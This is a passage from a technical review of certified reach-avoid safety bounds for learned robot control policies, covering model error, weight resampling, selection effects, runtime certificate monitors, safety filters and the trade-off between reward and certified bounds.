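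Each comparison also appears to rest on a single trained policy and dynamics model. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably with the random seed, which determines the initial policy and the data it collects. Running one policy 500 times measures that policy precisely but doesn't show how well another training run would do. Training with several seeds per layout would show whether reward-trained policies typically succeed 80% of the time or these were unlucky examples.

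None of the improvements is proven without upper bounds for the original policies, though computing those bounds might not have helped much. To prove that the point-mass robot improved in the 2021 test, the original policy's upper bound would have to be below 0.960. The original policy's lower bound was 0.294 below its simulated success rate of 0.738, and an upper bound the same distance above that rate would exceed 1. For the hovercraft, a proof is nearly impossible, because the original policy's true success probability was probably at least 0.97 and no valid upper bound can be lower than the true probability.

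### A later comparison with safety-trained policies

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have been published. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the closest later comparison in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RAPCPO, trains a policy to keep costs such as energy use low while reaching the goal safely with at least a chosen probability. They compared it with several methods that include safety in training. Some of these limit the expected cost of a run, and others limit the cost of the worst runs.

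RAPCPO had lower costs and higher success rates than every baseline on two simulated robots, one that hops and one that runs, with random noise added to their actions. It also did better than RC-PPO, a method designed for reach-avoid problems in deterministic systems, on two navigation tasks without noise. With equal training, RAPCPO succeeded in 78% and 89% of runs on these tasks, compared with 62% and 74% for RC-PPO.

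RAPCPO starts from a valid lower bound on the success probability but does not maximise it. The bound discounts late successes, so reaching the goal after $T$ steps counts as $\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that always reaches the goal after exactly 100 steps has a bound of $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. Like the noise cutoff in Wicker and colleagues' method, this discounting penalises long detours even when they are safe.

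To correct for this, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs. In the example, this gives 1, the true probability. In general, the result is an estimate that can be too high, so it is no longer a certificate. However, policies trained to maximise this estimate had lower costs than policies trained to maximise the valid bound.

Pan and colleagues also show how much the training signal matters. Their full method, which uses a signal that varies even away from the goal, succeeded in 94% of the hopping robot's runs. A version that received a signal only on reaching the goal succeeded in 32%, though both aimed for a high reach-avoid probability. A difference this large makes it risky to draw conclusions from a single reward-trained baseline.

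Pan and colleagues set the cost limit for the constrained baselines to the average cost that RAPCPO had achieved, which may have favoured RAPCPO in the comparison. They also did not certify the final policies. Their results are good evidence for building the training objective around the reach-avoid probability, but they leave open whether a policy trained for a high certified bound would be safer than one from a well-tuned safe reinforcement learning method.

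## What if the learned model is wrong?

A certified bound for a Bayesian neural network applies to the network, and Wicker and colleagues note that their results hold for one specific posterior. A bound of 0.95 means that a robot moving exactly as that posterior predicts would succeed with probability at least 0.95, but the real robot may move differently.

If the model is nearly right, a simple calculation limits the damage. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model and the real robot differ by at most $\delta$ in the probability of landing in any given set of next states. All values in the backward recursion lie between 0 and 1, so replacing the model by the real robot at one time step changes the success probability by at most $\delta$. After $N$ replacements,

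$$
P_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-N\delta.
$$

Even small errors use up this allowance quickly. If the model misplaces the next position by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, $\delta$ is about 0.04. A bound of 0.95 then falls to 0.55 over ten steps and to zero over 25. The true loss may be far smaller, because many such errors do not affect whether the robot hits an obstacle. But Wicker and colleagues do not measure $\delta$, so even this cautious conversion cannot be applied to their robot.

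### Why overconfidence can raise the bound

Different approximations to the posterior give different bounds for the same robot. Wicker and colleagues repeated their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment for the one-obstacle layout using *variational inference*, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior and is faster but less accurate.

| | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
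| Average bound, reward-trained policy | 0.399 | 0.212 |
| Average bound, synthesised policy | 0.762 | 0.789 |
| Simulated success, reward-trained policy | 83.2% | 78.9% |
| Simulated success, synthesised policy | 100% | 94% |

For the reward-trained policies, the bound was 1.88 times higher with variational inference. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the method's known tendency to underestimate uncertainty. In their plots, variational inference showed five to ten times less uncertainty about the dynamics than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

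Suppose, for example, that an action succeeds if the robot lands within 0.1 of a target point, and the posterior for the landing point is a Gaussian centred on the target. Ignoring noise, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a success probability of 0.683, and a standard deviation of 0.02 gives more than 0.999999. If the real robot always lands 0.15 from the target, it fails every time, whichever model was learned. An error of that size is unremarkable under the first model but practically impossible under the second.

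Overconfidence lowers the bound when the model predicts failure. If the posterior's centre is 0.12 from the target, the wide Gaussian gives a bound of 0.41 and the narrow one gives 0.16. But synthesis searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, and for those actions too narrow a posterior inflates the bound.

The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the two reward-trained policies also appear to differ, since each was trained with its own model. Certifying one policy under both posteriors would separate the two causes. After synthesis, the order reversed by a small margin, perhaps because the search under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found actions on which the sampled networks agree. The bounds also do not show which posterior is closer to the real robot.

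A poor model can produce a low bound. Wicker and colleagues also trained the variational model for 10, 50, 250 and 1,500 passes through the data. Its ten-step predictions were far from the robot's true path after 10 passes and still had large errors after 50, but the two longer runs came close to the true path. The certified bounds rose as the fit improved, though nothing in the method ensures that a bad model will have a low bound.

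### Do the weights change during a run?

Wicker and colleagues assume that the robot draws new network weights from the posterior at every time step, which they describe as common practice. A real robot has one mass and one coefficient of friction, and uncertainty about their values does not make them change between steps.

The probability of reaching the goal can depend heavily on whether the model is redrawn at each try or stays fixed. Suppose there are two equally likely models, one in which an action always reaches the goal and one in which it never does and leaves the state unchanged. If a new model is drawn at each try, the probability of reaching the goal within five tries is $1-0.5^5\approx0.97$. If the same model holds throughout, the probability is 0.5, however often the robot tries.

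For avoidance, the error can go the other way. Suppose an action has to hold the robot beside a drop for five steps, and it always works in one model and always fails in the other. With redrawn models the robot survives with probability $0.5^5\approx0.03$, and with a fixed one it survives with probability 0.5. More generally, let $p$ be the unknown probability of success at each try. The chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

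$$
1-(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^N\ \text{(redrawn)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]\ \text{(fixed)}.
$$

The first is never smaller than the second, because $(1-p)^N$ curves upwards as a function of $p$. If every step has to succeed, the redrawn model gives the lower probability, $(\mathbb{E}[p])^N$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[p^N]$.

Redrawing the weights at each step can underestimate the risk of collision. Suppose the model's uncertainty about the brakes gives the speed lost per step a standard deviation of 0.01. Over six steps of braking, redrawn weights produce independent errors that partly cancel, so the final speed has a standard deviation of 0.024. With fixed weights, the same error repeats at every step and the standard deviation is 0.06. The probability that the robot ends up no more than 0.05 faster than predicted is then 0.98 with redrawn weights and 0.80 with fixed ones.

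Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study both assumptions, which they call resampled and static, in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. Their example has two states, a start and an end. The chance of staying at the start is unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of leaving within five steps is 0.97 if the chance of staying is redrawn at each step and 0.83 if it is drawn once and then fixed.

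Dynamic programming can efficiently find the policy with the best average result over several candidate models if the models are redrawn. With one fixed but unknown model, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Benyamine and colleagues also prove that, among a broad class of objectives, dynamic programming works in general only for the average, the worst case and the best case.

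This convenience can lead synthesis to the wrong policy. Suppose the robot with two possible models also has a detour that succeeds with probability 0.8 under both. With redrawn models, five tries at the uncertain action look better than the detour because they seem to succeed with probability 0.97, but their real chance is 0.5. The best plan is to try the action once and take the detour if it fails, which succeeds with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.8=0.9$ if there is time for both. Redrawing treats reducible uncertainty, which *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) calls *epistemic*, as fresh noise. A failed try therefore leaves the redrawn model's predictions unchanged, so the model cannot represent the advantage of this plan.

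Certifying a fixed policy under fixed weights is much easier than finding the best one. With a posterior made of $M$ equally likely samples, the program can run the backward recursion separately for each sampled network $w$ and average only at the end:

$$
L_{\text{fixed}}(q)=\frac1M\sum_{w}K_0^{w}(q),\qquad K_k^{w}(q)=\eta^n\min_{q'}K_{k+1}^{w}(q'),
$$

where $q$ is a safe cell outside the goal and the minimum covers the cells that the next-state box touches. This takes about as many network evaluations as checking every sample in Algorithm 1, but more memory, since each network needs its own table of values. Wicker and colleagues do not report such a calculation, so it remains unclear how much redrawing affected their bounds.

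An interval Markov decision process handles uncertainty about the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities and computing the bound for the worst case. The adversary may choose new probabilities at every visit to a state, but it may also choose the same ones each time, so the bound also holds for a fixed true model within those ranges. If an action works in only one of two possible models, the interval for its success probability is [0, 1] and the lower bound is 0. This bound is conservative, but no higher guarantee is possible until data rule out the model in which the action fails.

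### When the search finds the model's mistakes

A search for the best policy in a learned model tends to favour policies whose chance of success the model overestimates. Suppose 50 routes each have a true success probability of 0.8, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.91. Exact calculation does not help, because the errors are in the model itself.

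A policy can discover transitions that the learned model misestimates and use them to earn high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, describes this problem, which researchers call *model exploitation*. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one-step errors that look harmless on average can matter a great deal once planning feeds the model's predictions back into it. Part of the problem is that training a model minimises its prediction error, while the agent's goal is a high reward, a mismatch described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). An error in a narrow gap between two obstacles hardly affects the model's overall prediction error but may determine the agent's reward.

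*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that when policies may change their action rule from step to step, as the synthesised tables do, any two models have such a pair unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A similar result holds for large sets of policies whose action rule stays the same, and even limiting the choice to a short list of policies does not rule out exploitability in general. For gradual training, the paper adds that if some small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality, a reversed pair exists nearby.

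These proofs are for finite systems with discounted rewards. They show only that a reversed pair of policies exists, and both policies may be poor or differ only slightly in value. The paper therefore defines a weaker condition that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which a sufficiently accurate model satisfies it. The limit $N\delta$ gives a similar rule for reach-avoid problems. With $\delta=0.01$ and a tolerable loss of 0.05, the horizon is five steps.

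The evidence on how often exploitation does harm is mixed. The drone model that treated observed turbulence frequencies as exact badly overestimated how well its controller would perform. By contrast, *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans by gradient ascent inside a learned model, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging a two-link arm upright, in a test of three training runs with ten episodes each. The paper suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step kept errors from building up. A 50-step certificate has neither advantage because it requires predicting the whole run in advance.

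The policy is most likely to exploit model errors where data are scarce. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two methods for learning from a fixed dataset, MOReL and MOPO, which therefore discourage the policy from entering uncertain regions or subtract a penalty for uncertainty. A BNN certificate has a similar effect, because where the sampled networks disagree, some of them usually predict a bad cell, which lowers the bound. This protection depends on how well the posterior captures the model's uncertainty, so it weakens if variational inference understates that uncertainty by a factor of five or ten.

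### Choosing the best of many test results

Selection also causes errors when nobody uses a learned model at all. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies in separate runs on the real robot and computes a 95% lower confidence bound for each. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high is

$$
1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64.
$$

The engineer then picks the policy with the highest bound, and that bound is more likely than the others to be false. If all 20 policies are equally good and have the same number of test runs, the highest bound is false whenever any of the bounds is false, which happens 64% of the time.

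One simple remedy is to divide the allowed error among the 20 policies, so that each bound has an error probability of $0.05/20=0.0025$ and all 20 hold together with at least 95% confidence. Showing a success probability of 99% then takes 597 runs without a failure for each policy instead of 299. Another is to choose one policy using any available data and then test only that policy in 299 new runs.

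Fresh runs in the learned model would correct this kind of error but not model exploitation, because a policy that exploits an inaccuracy in the model will still pass every test run there. Wicker and colleagues' bounds are proofs, so they need no correction for selection, but any error in the posterior affects all of them.

### One confidence statement for every policy

A model built from data can solve both problems if it is a set of possible systems that contains the true one. DARSY, the tool by Badings and colleagues, works this way. It divides the allowed error $\beta$ equally among all the probability intervals in the model. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every interval is then correct, and the true system is one of those that the adversary may choose. In that case the worst-case calculation is a valid lower bound for any policy on the grid, so

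$$
\Pr\big[\,P(\pi)\ge L(\pi)\ \text{for every policy }\pi\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\beta.
$$

The guarantee holds for all policies at once with confidence $1-\beta$, so the search can compare billions of policies on the same data and pick the one with the highest bound without lowering that confidence. The confidence depends on the number of intervals, not the number of policies. The search also cannot break the guarantee by exploiting errors in the model, because the adversary gives a low score to any policy that looks good only because of those errors.

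Every choice made from the data needs a share of the error allowance. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, warn that some published methods reuse the same allowance at several stages instead of dividing it. They add that a bound proved for one fixed choice does not automatically cover a choice that depends on the data.

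This matters, for example, in a car-parking test by Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. They built an IMDP from 200 million noisy transitions and allowed each interval an error probability of $0.05/10{,}000$. The model has 8,199 transitions, so the error probabilities add up to less than 0.05, and they conclude that the model is correct with probability at least 0.95. But each transition combines intervals from nine smaller cells, and in each of these cells the program compares 121 control inputs and picks the one whose interval looks best. The published count appears to leave out both the smaller cells and the rejected inputs.

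There are about 23 million intervals in total, but correcting for all of them widens each one only slightly. Each combination of small cell and input has about 1,275 samples. If all of them land in the same target cell, the lower end of the interval is 0.990 with the published allowance and 0.984 with the stricter one.

DARSY avoids a related problem by collecting two batches of samples. The first, smaller batch determines which cells an action is likely to reach, and the second gives the intervals for those cells. Because the batches are independent, the choice of cells cannot bias the intervals. DARSY treats landing anywhere else as failure, so an obstacle that both batches missed still counts against the policy, as part of the probability of landing elsewhere.

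The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The Lipschitz constant must be correct or too large.
- The samples must be independent, and the noise must have the same distribution in every sample and during operation.
- The real robot must behave like the simulator that supplied the samples.

Data alone can't fully justify the first assumption. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) estimates the constant from samples and proves that the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$ for $n$ samples and $d$ state variables, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 128 times as much with four. The result is also asymptotic (it describes the error as $n$ grows without limit), so it does not certify the estimate from any particular dataset.

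Wu, Wagner and colleagues consider guarantees over many steps generally infeasible without such a constant. They prove a weaker guarantee for a single step. With high confidence, a large fraction of the states in the safe set have a high probability of staying in it at the next step. A policy could still spend most of its time in the rest of the safe set.

### Checks after synthesis

New test runs are the most direct check. In Badings and colleagues' 13 benchmarks, no certified bound exceeded the success rate in new simulations. This is a useful test of the mathematics and the code, but it cannot reveal differences between the simulator and the robot, because the new runs came from the same simulator as the data.

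Refuting a certificate takes far fewer tests on the real robot than replacing it would. Suppose the certificate gives a lower bound of 0.9 on the success probability, and the robot fails in 10 of 50 runs. If the bound held for the real robot, 10 or more failures would occur with probability at most 0.025, which is good reason to distrust the model. Fifty runs without a failure would establish only that the success probability is at least about 0.94, at 95% confidence.

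*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* describes a way to check certificates while the robot works, including the reach-avoid supermartingale, whose value must fall on average at each step. A single rise can happen by chance, so it doesn't show that the certificate is wrong. The monitor therefore starts with one unit of imaginary money and simulates bets that the value will fall by less than it should. If the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, and by the maximal inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% however long it runs.

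In the paper's example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target at each step, or slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. If the monitor always bets half its money, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average factor at the expected slip rate is 1. If a steeper slope raises the slip rate to 1/2, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 32 steps.

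In experiments on three control systems with known violations, a monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs. Monitors that weighted all past observations equally, or favoured recent ones, did so in less than 30%. In a building whose heat loss had increased by 8%, the first monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, typically after about 3,000 observations, and the other two never detected it. When a controller lost 5% of its strength, the certificate failed at every step, but each monitor detected this in less than half of the runs. When the loss was 20%, all the monitors detected it in every run.

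A robot whose runs last 50 steps cannot supply thousands of observations unless the monitor carries its accumulated evidence over from one run to the next. A lack of alarms does not prove that the certificate holds, since the violation may be small or lie in states the robot has not visited. An alarm means that the proof has failed, but the policy may still be safe. The paper leaves open how to repair the policy afterwards.

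The same kind of betting could probably be used to monitor the tables of Wicker and colleagues. If the model is right, the bound $K_k$ of the robot's current cell never falls on average from one step to the next, so the monitor could bet on a fall. But the bound is conservative, so small model errors would be hard to detect. The noise cutoff alone allows for a loss of about 4% per step.

When new data change the model, the old certificate no longer applies. Wicker and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that the bounds are valid only for a specific trained network, so an engineer has to rerun the certification after every update, even if the policy stays the same. If the lower bound drops after an update, the earlier model may have been overconfident. With statistical bounds, recertifying after each round and stopping at the first success is another form of selection, and over 20 rounds at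 95% confidence each, the chance of an error could again reach 64%. Wu, Wagner and colleagues suggest *confidence sequences* for such cases. These bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the engineer can check as often as necessary and stop at any point.

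## What does a higher bound cost?

Every time an engineer recertifies a policy, the program goes through all the cells and time steps again. For the point-mass robot this takes hours, although training the policy and the dynamics model takes only minutes. Raising the bound can also reduce performance, because the policy that is easiest to certify may be slow or waste energy.

### Counting the evaluations

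Filling in a table of actions takes about $t^c N m^n$ evaluations of the one-step bound. Certification has only one action per cell to check, so it needs about $N m^n$. For $m=50$ cells per coordinate, $n=4$ coordinates, $N=50$ time steps and $t^c=100$ candidate actions, certification and synthesis need

$$
50\times50^4\approx312\text{ million}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 100\times50\times50^4\approx31\text{ billion}.
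$$

Algorithm 2 draws 250 networks for each action it scores, so synthesis would pass almost eight trillion boxes through a network. The resulting table would hold 312 million actions, each consisting of two four-byte forces, and would take up 2.5 gigabytes.

The grid in Wicker and colleagues' experiments was smaller than this, because their velocity range fits only about eight cells. On 90 processor cores, certification over 50 time steps took about 6 hours and synthesis about 8. Training the initial policy and the model took around 10 minutes. Synthesis took only about 1.3 times as long as certification, although the formula predicts 100 times as long for 100 actions. The paper does not explain the difference, so the formula is a poor guide to the relative running times of the two programs.

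The growth in work with the number of state variables is a more serious problem. A robot that moves in three dimensions has six state variables, and with 50 cells per variable the computation takes 2,500 times as many evaluations as for the robot on the floor. If the running time grew in proportion, six hours would become about 20 months. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the work by 16 for four state variables and by 64 for six, while doubling the deadline only doubles it.

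### How the larger examples avoid the grid

Wicker and colleagues (2021) report results for a simulated car with 23 state variables and two controls, which they describe as 25-dimensional. Splitting each state variable into only two intervals would give 8.4 million cells, and ten intervals would give $10^{23}$. They therefore bounded the probability that the car's next action does not take it further from the goal, instead of certifying a reach-avoid specification. This bound requires only one step and no backward recursion.

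This property is much weaker than reach-avoid. A car that never moves satisfies it at every step, and a car that has to back away from an obstacle violates it. The guarantee also weakens over time. If the property holds with probability 0.95 at each step, the guaranteed probability that it holds for 20 steps in a row is only $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$.

The 2023 tests with larger versions of the point-mass robot also covered only one step at a time. Wicker and colleagues still obtained a bound of about 0.5 with 48 dimensions, but the bound for two such steps in a row would be only about 0.25.

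Leaving some variables out of the grid also reduces the number of cells. In the 2021 experiments, Wicker and colleagues did this for variables that do not affect safety, such as the direction of the car's main sensor. If an omitted variable affects the motion, a proof over many steps has to allow for every value the variable might take, which loosens the bound.

### Three ways to combine reward and bound

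A reach-avoid specification does not measure speed or energy use. With a deadline of 50 steps, arriving at step 49 counts as much as arriving at step 5, however much energy the robot uses. The designer has to decide how much reward to give up for a higher bound.

Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes, and its operator must prove that it will succeed with a probability of at least 0.80. The reward is higher for faster trips that use less energy.

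| Route | Reward | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.70 |
| Narrow aisle | 8.6 | 0.80 |
| Wide aisle | 8 | 0.90 |
| Long detour | 3 | 0.95 |

A search that maximises the bound alone picks the long detour, which earns 5 points less reward than the wide aisle and has a bound 0.05 higher. It would still pick the detour if the bound were only 0.001 higher, even though such a small difference may come entirely from the bounding method.

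A weighted sum, $r+\lambda L$, takes both into account. Maximising it selects the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 10, the wide aisle between 10 and 100, and the detour above 100. The designer has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error and change it whenever the units of reward change. At $\lambda=5$, the robot takes the shortcut and misses the required bound.

The narrow aisle has the highest reward of any route that meets the requirement, but no value of $\lambda$ selects it. It scores higher than the shortcut only when $\lambda$ is above 14, and higher than the wide aisle only when $\lambda$ is below 6. A weighted sum can miss such compromises whatever its weights. The objective that Wicker and colleagues used in 2021 also combines reward and bound, so it may have the same weakness.

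Maximising reward subject to a minimum bound of 0.80 selects the narrow aisle. This formulation suits an operator with a fixed requirement, but it gives no credit for exceeding the minimum. Here, the wide aisle would raise the bound by 0.10 and reduce the reward by only 0.6 points. If the requirement were 0.96, no route would qualify, and the search would need another objective to make progress. A loose bound can also exclude a good policy. The shortcut, for example, might succeed 97% of the time even though its bound is too low to qualify.

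The robot can do better still by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the shortcut and the wide aisle, its average reward is 9 and its bound is 0.80. An operator may reasonably refuse this, because the guarantee would be only 0.70 on half of the trips.

The 2023 synthesis maximises only the bound. Wicker and colleagues report the synthesised policies' success rates but not their rewards, so their experiments don't show how much raising the bounds reduces reward.

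### Optimising within a certified set of policies

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* minimises an expected cost subject to a minimum satisfaction probability. The method first builds an IMDP in which each action represents a range of control inputs. For example, an action might allow any force from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas an ordinary IMDP would allow only 0.5. The transition intervals cover every input in the range and every state in the cell, so the bound holds whichever of those inputs the robot uses.

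During the run, the robot chooses an input from this range by *model predictive control*, which plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again. The planner uses a simplified model of the dynamics, but errors in this model affect only the objective being minimised. If the planner finds no solution, the robot can apply any input in the range and keep the guarantee. The guarantee still requires the true dynamics and the noise distribution to be known.

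The paper tests the method on a car that must climb a hill and a simple steerable car that must avoid obstacles. The cost combines distance from the goal with control effort, averaged over 100 simulated runs.

| Task | Freedom around each input | Certified bound | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | None | 0.991 | 193 |
| Hill | ±0.1 | 0.987 | 91 |
| Hill | ±0.2 | 0.744 | 92 |
| Steerable car | None | 0.997 | 1,771 |
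| Steerable car | ±0.15 steering, ±0.3 speed | 0.992 | 1,730 |
| Steerable car | ±0.2 steering, ±0.4 speed | 0.121 | 1,909 |

On the hill task, lowering the bound by 0.004 cut the cost by 53%, which is good evidence that a policy chosen for its bound alone can be very wasteful. For the steerable car, the cost fell by only about 2%. In both tasks, too much freedom lowered the bound sharply without reducing the cost any further.

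On a third task, the published bound rises from 0.892 to 0.898 when the freedom increases from ±0.3 to ±0.5. With the same cells and central inputs, a wider range cannot improve the worst case, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

The main drawback of a higher bound is the computation it requires during the run. On a laptop, planning took about seven seconds per step for the hill and five for the steerable car, which is too slow for most robots. The planning problem can also grow exponentially with the number of cells. A robot that runs out of time can use the central input and keep its guarantee, but loses the saving.

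### Wrapping a learned policy

An engineer may already have a controller that reliably reaches the goal but performs poorly. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines such a controller, as a fallback, with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning. The method, CALF-Wrapper, chooses between the two at each step using the learned policy's *critic*, a network that estimates future reward.

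The wrapper stores the critic's initial estimate as a benchmark. When the current estimate exceeds the benchmark by at least a fixed amount $\nu$, the learned policy acts and that estimate becomes the new benchmark. The learned policy also acts at some random steps, with a probability that shrinks over time. The fallback acts at all other steps.

These rules give the learned policy only a finite number of turns. If $\nu=0.05$ and the critic's estimate starts at −10 and cannot exceed 0, the benchmark can rise at most 200 times. The probabilities of the random turns have a finite sum, so those turns eventually stop too, and the fallback controls the system from then on. Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback eventually reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every state, the combination does too.

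The guarantee has no deadline and does not cover obstacle avoidance. The learned policy could crash on its first turn, before the fallback acts. Wrapping a policy that has a certified reach-avoid bound of 0.9 would therefore not preserve that bound.

The next table gives results for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. Each figure comes from 100 simulated runs, and a return closer to zero is better. The learned policy was meant to supply at least 10% of the actions in the low-trust setting and 95% in the high-trust setting. The targets don't account for the fallback always acting inside the goal set, so under high trust the well-trained policy supplied only about 40% of the actions.

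| Controller | Return, well-trained policy | Goal reached | Return, poorly trained policy | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Wrapper, low trust | −203 | 100% | −376 | 100% |
| Wrapper, high trust | −306 | 84% | −1,051 | 2% |
| Learned policy alone | −341 | 77% | −1,096 | 0% |

The combination did much better than either controller alone when the policy was well trained and trust was low. With a poorly trained policy, high trust almost removed the benefit of the fallback. The failures do not contradict the theorem, because the runs ended before the fallback had enough time.

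Such failures don't always show up in the return. In another task, a robot could collect a treasure on its way to the goal. Raising the target for the learned policy's share of the steps from 35% to 70% left the average return at about 34, but the share of runs that ended in the goal fell from 100% to 6%.

The wrapper needs little computation and solves no planning problem. If the critic requires only the current state, each step takes one evaluation of the critic and one of whichever policy acts.

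### Filters that override unsafe actions

A *safety filter*, or *shield*, checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that are unsafe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks the proposed action, and a rule for intervening.

The filter can switch to the fallback when the system reaches the edge of the safe set, or it can make the smallest change to the policy's action that restores safety. If the policy outputs a force of 0.8 and the largest safe force is 0.5, a switching filter might brake fully, while a least-change filter would apply 0.5. Switching doesn't alter the policy's actions until the system reaches the edge, but it can make the robot jerk back and forth if the policy keeps driving it there. The least-change filter gives smoother motion,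 but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the certificate is valid, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. This guarantees only that the system avoids unsafe states, so a filter could still hold a robot in front of an obstacle forever. Someone also has to compute the certificate. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical grid methods when there are few state variables and learned certificates when there are many. Marzari and colleagues point out that a learned certificate needs verification too, so the verification work moves from the policy to the certificate. They add that shielding methods with runtime guarantees have been demonstrated mainly on small, discrete problems.

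The tables from Wicker and colleagues' dynamic programming could also be used to build a filter, and this one would preserve a reach-avoid bound. Let $K^*_k(q)$ be the certified bound of the best action in cell $q$ at step $k$. The filter accepts a learned policy's action if its certified score is at most $\beta$ below $K^*_k(q)$, and otherwise takes the best action. Each step then loses at most $\beta$, so from a starting cell $q_0$

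$$
P(\text{filtered policy})\;\ge\;K^*_0(q_0)-N\beta.
$$

With $K^*_0(q_0)=0.90$, $N=50$ and $\beta=0.001$, the bound is 0.85. The filter could also keep a running total of the losses and allow larger ones at some steps, as long as the total stays below 0.05. It would have to store the tables and score at least one action per step. Wicker and colleagues do not test such a filter, so the reward it would recover is unknown.

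### Tighten the bound or keep searching?

Using smaller cells usually raises the bound without changing the policy. Searching for a better policy can also raise it, so an engineer with limited computing time has to decide which to try first.

An engineer can simulate runs of the learned model to decide whether to tighten the calculation of the bound or search for a better policy. Five hundred runs of 50 steps take 25,000 network evaluations, a tiny fraction of the work of certification. Suppose the requirement is 0.80 and the certified bound is 0.70. If the policy succeeds in 97% of simulated runs, the calculation is too loose and a tighter one may be enough. If it succeeds in 74%, no valid bound is likely to reach 0.80, so the engineer needs a better policy. If it succeeds in 82%, a tighter calculation would have to close nearly the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.82, so searching for a new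 policy is probably the better choice.

Some ways of tightening the bound take much less computation than others. Raising $\eta$ increases the highest value the bound can reach without adding any evaluations. For the three-layer model, using more posterior samples raised the bound considerably and added 50% to the running time, while halving the width of the cells would take 16 times as long. Tighter network bounds can take much more computation. Wicker and colleagues note that the running time of the method by Berrada and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

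Another option is to refine only part of the grid. Verifiers often split a region only where the first bound is inconclusive, although Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case. For a fixed starting state, only the cells that the robot might visit affect the bound, so the rest do not need refining.

By the formula, synthesis with 100 actions takes as much computation as certifying one fixed policy on a grid with 3.2 times as many cells along each of four coordinates, since $3.2^4\approx100$. This would favour tightening the current policy's bound whenever that policy already succeeds often enough. But synthesis took 8 hours and certification 6, so a new search takes only as long as certifying the current policy with cells about 7% narrower, which suggests searching instead. Until someone explains the difference between the formula and the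 measured times, engineers should time both programs on their own problem.

Where the bound is 0 for every action, the engineer has to tighten the calculation before a search can help. Elsewhere, it makes sense to search on a coarse grid, simulate the best few policies, and run the compute-heavy calculation only on those that succeed often enough, because a certificate no longer applies once the policy changes.

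A tighter calculation can also improve performance when the search must meet a minimum bound. If smaller cells raised the shortcut's bound from 0.70 to 0.82, the delivery robot could take the shortcut and earn a reward of 10 instead of 8.6.
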